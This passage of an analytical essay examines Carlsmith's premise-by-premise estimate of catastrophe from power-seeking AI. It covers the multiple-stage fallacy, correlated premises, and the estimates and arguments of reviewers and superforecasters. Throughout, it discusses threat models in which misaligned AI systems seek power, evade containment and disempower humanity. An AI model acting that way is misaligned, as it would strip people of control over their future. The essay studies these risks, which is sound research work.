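2. It is much harder to build practically PS-aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.6%, close to the original. The second number is 35% instead of 40% because this version no longer assumes strong incentives, and Carlsmith thinks that without them a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. The shorter argument should give a probability at least as high as the longer one, since it covers every scenario in the longer one and some others, but a difference of half a percentage point is trivial for numbers this rough.

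If the result depended mainly on the number of premises, halving that number should have raised it a lot. The comparison is only weak evidence, because Carlsmith already knew the longer version's result and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He concedes that he had become used to thinking in six premises and doubts that the exercise removes much bias.

Carlsmith also wrote versions of the argument with every premise stated optimistically, to counter the feeling that a low probability is always the sceptical choice. This is a useful check because giving 40% to "alignment will be much harder" may feel cautious, but it also means giving 60% to "alignment won't be much harder", which may feel less cautious. His estimate of about 95% for avoiding catastrophe is consistent with the original 5% for catastrophe.

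Carlsmith's better reply is that some things do require many conditions. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day a man will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. It makes sense to judge each part separately, because someone who judged the prediction as a single claim might well overestimate its probability. Merging premises can therefore hide how much has to happen, although splitting them can also exaggerate it. Carlsmith thinks three premises is close to the minimum for his argument, because people can reasonably disagree about whether AI arrives, whether alignment is hard and whether humanity fails to cope.

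Soares has shown how the 5% figure could be an artefact of the method, but not that it is one. Anyone who believes it is an artefact still has to say which of the six credences is too low, and why.

### Learning from the earlier premises

A more serious problem is that people may not give truly conditional probabilities. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver, in his Trump forecast, probably judged the later stages using his original view of Trump. He should have used the view he would hold after watching Trump get through all the earlier stages.

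A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an argument has three premises, and the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each premise has a 90% chance of being true in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in a safe one, and the premises are independent within each kind of world. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should give each premise 50% on its own. Multiplying those numbers gives 12.5%.

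But if the first premise turns out to be true, the world is probably a dangerous one. The chance of that rises from 50% to 90%, so the second premise now has an 82% chance:

(90% × 90%) + (10% × 10%) = 82%

If the second premise is also true, the chance of being in a dangerous world is almost 99%, and the third premise has an 89% chance of being true. The correct product is therefore 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36.5%, nearly three times the naive answer. The chain rule is valid, but the naive calculation put the wrong numbers into it.

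Carlsmith's premises could share causes in a similar way. If governments and companies are generally incompetent, they are more likely to deploy dangerous systems and to mishandle the first disasters. A sudden leap in capabilities would make alignment harder to test and disempowerment harder to stop. Carlsmith suggested both to Soares as possible links between the premises, along with Yudkowsky being right about AI in general.

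Carlsmith allowed for some of this. He wrote that the chance of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" once the earlier premises are true, and his 65% reflects that. He also thinks a good argument should make a shared cause its own premise, so people can estimate it directly. In Trump's case, the premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. But the technical difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well institutions respond. If those are connected, it is mainly because one person's general outlook turns out to be right about all of them.

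A 2023 analysis took the credences that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to its six premises and calculated the correlation between each pair of premises across reviewers. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, so reviewers who gave a high number to one premise tended to give high numbers to others. If each correlation were independently as likely to be positive as negative, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time.

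The correlations are not independent, however, because each premise appears in five of them. The analysis also left out one anonymous reviewer and filled in Soares's missing answers by splitting his three-premise numbers evenly, which could create some correlation by itself. Its author told readers to put almost no trust in the result. More importantly, the analysis compares different people. The result is what one would expect if a few general attitudes shaped each person's answers to several premises, but it can't show that Carlsmith or anyone else failed to update properly from one premise to the next.

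The same issue arises when updating on events since 2021. Soares was more confident than Carlsmith that very capable AI would arrive by 2070, and far more pessimistic about what would follow. Rapid progress should therefore make his other predictions a little more credible, but not much, because many people expected rapid progress and were optimistic about the results.

### Whether safety is what needs many things to go right

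Carlsmith agrees that his product is a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Someone might accidentally deploy a misaligned system that didn't look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. A system that didn't meet the full APS definition might also seek power.

The second of these possibilities helps to correct a misreading of his 80% for Incentives. The premise is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems in particular, not agentic AI in general. One critic described the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI at all, which would be absurdly low. Carlsmith's remaining 20% is mainly for worlds in which other kinds of AI do most of the valuable work, and somebody could still build an APS system in those worlds.

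The dispute is about how much these routes add. Carlsmith thinks that almost any scenario in which AI takes over includes enormous damage, full disempowerment and the loss of humanity's future, so he sees few ways for a catastrophe to bypass the last three premises. It is more likely to bypass Incentives or Alignment difficulty, for example if alignment turns out to be easy and people get it wrong anyway. He doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, the total would only double, to about 10%.

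Soares's deeper objection is that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires many things to happen, when safety may be the one that does. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and competently. A person trying to sound uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and leave a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. These aren't Soares's own estimates, but they illustrate how the same cautious habit can produce a very high or very low risk, depending on which outcome someone splits into stages. Carlsmith's positive versions don't address this objection, because they treat any one of the reassuring premises as enough for safety.

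Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, made a similar point using board games. Good players often think about positions from which they would probably win, and Lifland thinks people should likewise ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody will deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to imagine a particular system and ask whether it would take over, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may eventually be. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of never causing a takeover, the chance that none of them causes one is about 60%.

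Carlsmith found Soares's example helpful but doubted that its three conditions were all necessary for survival. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. If the conditions aren't all necessary, 22.5% is too low for survival, just as 5% is too low for catastrophe if the six premises aren't all necessary. He told Lifland that aiming for a near-ideal future would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing well-behaved AI. Lifland answered that the future only had to be stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state in which nobody deploys power-seeking AI is important, and that he could have emphasised it more.

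The two ways of dividing up the problem must give the same answer if people use them correctly, because the chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it add up to 100%. Which one is easier to use well depends largely on whether people can recover from mistakes. If a single misaligned system could take over before anyone reacted, every developer would have to get things right, and Soares's framing would be more natural. If failures start small and people can contain them, catastrophe requires a long run of bad decisions, and Carlsmith's framing fits better. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about which of these is more likely. Soares thinks that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, and that governments would waste the warning if one did appear. He points to the response to COVID-19, which did not lead to a worldwide ban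 on risky virus research. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but still offers nuclear power, where the accidents were much smaller, as a counterexample.

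## What reviewers and forecasters estimated instead

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probability for each premise. It published twelve of the reviews, two of them anonymously. Most reviewers filled in a step-by-step questionnaire about the argument, like the one in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), and Carlsmith replied to some of the reviews. The reviewers' overall estimates of catastrophe by 2070 range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median is just under 3%, and seven of the twelve are below Carlsmith's 5%.

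Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to give a similar survey to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy lists the contract at $231,000. The superforecasters answered alone in September 2022. They then moved to a shared platform, where they could challenge each other and other people could join the discussion, and made their last updates in May 2023. To check for the multiple-stage fallacy, they were also asked whether multiplying their six probabilities gave a different result from estimating the probability of the catastrophe directly.

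The table has five of the reviewers. Daniel Kokotajlo later co-founded the AI Futures Project, and David Wallace is a philosopher of physics.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
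| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, September 2022 (medians) | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.3% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

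Soares is missing because he answered the version with three premises, to which Carlsmith had given 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's numbers were much higher:

85% × 95% × 95% ≈ 77%

Soares thought even his 77% estimate was a bit low. Most of the probability he left for avoiding catastrophe comes from the chance that humanity has more time than he expects. He also used a broader idea than Carlsmith's of which AI systems are worth worrying about, so they weren't estimating exactly the same thing.

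### Why the medians don't multiply

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians from September 2022 gives 0.9%. If each person's own six numbers are multiplied first, which is possible for 20 of the 21, the median product is only about 0.14%. A single tiny answer brings a person's product close to zero, but different people gave their tiny answers to different premises, so these answers have little effect on the median for each premise. One person was certain that alignment would be difficult but gave High-impact failures 0.001%. Another gave 0.1% to both Disempowerment and Catastrophe.

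The superforecasters' overall estimates had a median of 0.3%, about twice the median product of their premise probabilities. Some individual gaps were much larger. One person gave 15% overall, but their premise probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5% overall, with a product of 0.007%. These two might have been correcting for the multiple-stage fallacy, but each person's overall figure is identical to their answer for Disempowerment, so they may have misread the question.

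The public spreadsheet has only the medians for May 2023. The median probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate was 1%. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% was also higher than the product of his premise probabilities, 44%, and he raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern.

### Where the disagreement lies

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians for those premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So they thought it more likely that companies would want to build APS systems and find them hard to align, but about fifty times less likely that this would then end in catastrophe, with a factor of eight coming from the disempowerment premise alone.

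The reviewers also differed widely on Alignment difficulty and on Disempowerment, where answers ranged from under 1% to 95%. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gave Alignment difficulty 15% because he thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team thought alignment would probably be hard but gave High-impact failures 10%, expecting people to learn from warning shots. If they didn't, the engineer put Disempowerment at 90%. The reviewers disagreed much less about Incentives, which everyone who answered except Thorstad put at 50% or higher.

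Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, accepted Carlsmith's numbers for the three premises from Incentives to High-impact failures. He found it quite plausible that AI would do a trillion dollars of damage, but he expected people to stop it after that. He gave China as an existing example of a very misaligned agent, one that has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, controls the second-largest military and probably seeks power. China worried him, but he thought competition was generally very good at keeping such agents in check, and he expected it to work on AI too. He argued that a misaligned system would appear in a world already full of other AI systems, including ones built for cyber defence and ones that rival militaries had programmed to fight each other. If it got out of hand, the US Navy could intercept shipments of computer chips, and missiles could destroy its data centres.

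Carlsmith replied that this was mainly an argument against one system taking over the world, which he did not assume. He imagined many powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems might be evenly matched and hold each other in check, but humans would still lose power if they could no longer compete with any of the systems. Humans might stay competitive by learning to build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones. They might also rely on other advantages, such as control of computing power and existing weapons, but Carlsmith thought these would help only temporarily, at best, if AI kept improving. He was also less confident that people could get one misaligned system to fight another for them, because they would be tempted to give their system more resources and autonomy to help it win.

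Carlsmith has the stronger argument here. Other countries can contain China because their abilities are comparable to China's, but the two of them disagree about whether human abilities would remain comparable to AI's. The comparison works better for the early period, when misaligned systems are not yet very powerful. If progress is gradual, Carlsmith expects humans and AI systems to bargain and trade in complicated ways at that stage, which he finds somewhat comforting.

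The two also disagreed about the Catastrophe premise. Aschenbrenner thought people would fight hard against an AI system with terrible goals, so the systems that took over would mostly be only slightly misaligned, such as one that might maximise GDP and neglect opera. He compared this to a political party one dislikes winning an election. Carlsmith answered that in most worlds where the first five premises hold, people would have wanted to stop the takeover and failed. He also expected that if a system pushed GDP to an extreme, GDP would no longer track human welfare as it does now.

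Because Aschenbrenner mostly left these milder takeovers out of his 20% for Disempowerment, that number doesn't measure quite the same thing as Carlsmith's 40%.

People with high estimates were much less confident that there would be a useful warning. Kokotajlo, whose median date for APS systems was 2030, thought there were many ways warning shots might not happen, and that society would respond badly to any that occurred.

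Soares argued that a mind's abilities increase in jumps as its thinking improves. He said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. Similarly, an AI system that gets 90% of the way to designing deadly nanomachines doesn't have 90% of a weapon, but a slightly better system might be able to kill everyone. Carlsmith pointed out that the line between flying and not flying also seems sharp, yet the first aeroplanes in 1903 travelled only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. He found the engineers example more convincing, and thought it plausible that one large increase in model size could produce a similar gap.

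### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that the superforecasters had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but that he hadn't moved heavily towards theirs. The arguments in their reviews hadn't persuaded him much, he didn't know how far to defer to the numbers alone, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. Still, he reasoned that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him at least a little less worried. He was least willing to defer on Catastrophe, which he regards as largely an ethical question.

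Carlsmith was right to take some notice of the forecasters' estimates. Good forecasters may be better at weighing arguments than at writing them down, as he acknowledged, so someone who writes an unimpressive review can still give a good estimate.

### How much weight the numbers deserve

The twelve reviewers are not a representative sample. Open Philanthropy approached some because they had well-developed views that were more optimistic or more pessimistic than Carlsmith's, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Some came through the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Open Philanthropy did not prioritize finding out what machine-learning researchers thought, and few mainstream ones took part. With a group this small, two more pessimists would have raised the median from about 3% to about 6%, so the reviewers' reasons are more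 useful than their median estimate.

The superforecasters had proven records, but mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. Hadshar, in an account of a larger tournament written with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that there is little evidence on whether their accuracy extends to technical subjects or the distant future. In that 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. However, one participant later said that their subgroup had barely argued.

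In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for a more focused project described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The two groups still ended far apart, with a median estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 of 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

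Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters did worse on AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But short-term accuracy was unrelated to how worried people were about long-term risks, so these results don't show that the pessimists are right about those risks.

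Some successful forecasters gave higher estimates. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings in 2022. Its members' combined estimate of the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 was 25%, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. Many members belonged to effective altruism, a movement where worry about AI is common. Those who had not been highly involved in the movement before joining the group gave 14%. This is still far above the superforecasters' 1%, though the superforecasters' deadline was 2070, not 2100.

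### The superforecasters' timelines, three years on

In May 2023 the superforecasters also gave a 12% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. These numbers are surprisingly low compared with their 80% for Timelines. Carlsmith noted that the estimates are compatible because AGI and APS systems are defined differently, but he wasn't sure the difference justified such a large gap.

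Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but 12% by 2043 now looks much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2047. These answers imply very roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The survey used a different panel and definition, so not all of the increase comes from forecasters changing their minds.

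Even the 2026 superforecasters seem to have underestimated near-term AI progress. They expected that by the end of the year, AI agents would complete software tasks of about 3.5 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI, but that alone doesn't make them wrong about the risk. They gave Timelines 80%, and raising only that number to 100% would increase their overall estimate from 1% to just 1.25%. Timelines matters much more for Wallace, who gave it 10%. If APS systems were certain to arrive, his next four numbers would multiply to 17%. He was optimistic partly because he suspected that people would have to understand an AI system's goals to build an APS system. That will look doubtful if today's poorly understood training methods turn out to be enough.

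### The newest estimates

In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Most of them had chosen to work on these risks, so a high estimate is unsurprising.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a broader panel in May and June about the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Neither estimate is directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because the question includes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI and excludes takeovers that kill fewer people.

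The panel thought smaller disasters were likely. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether early disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a much larger one could happen.
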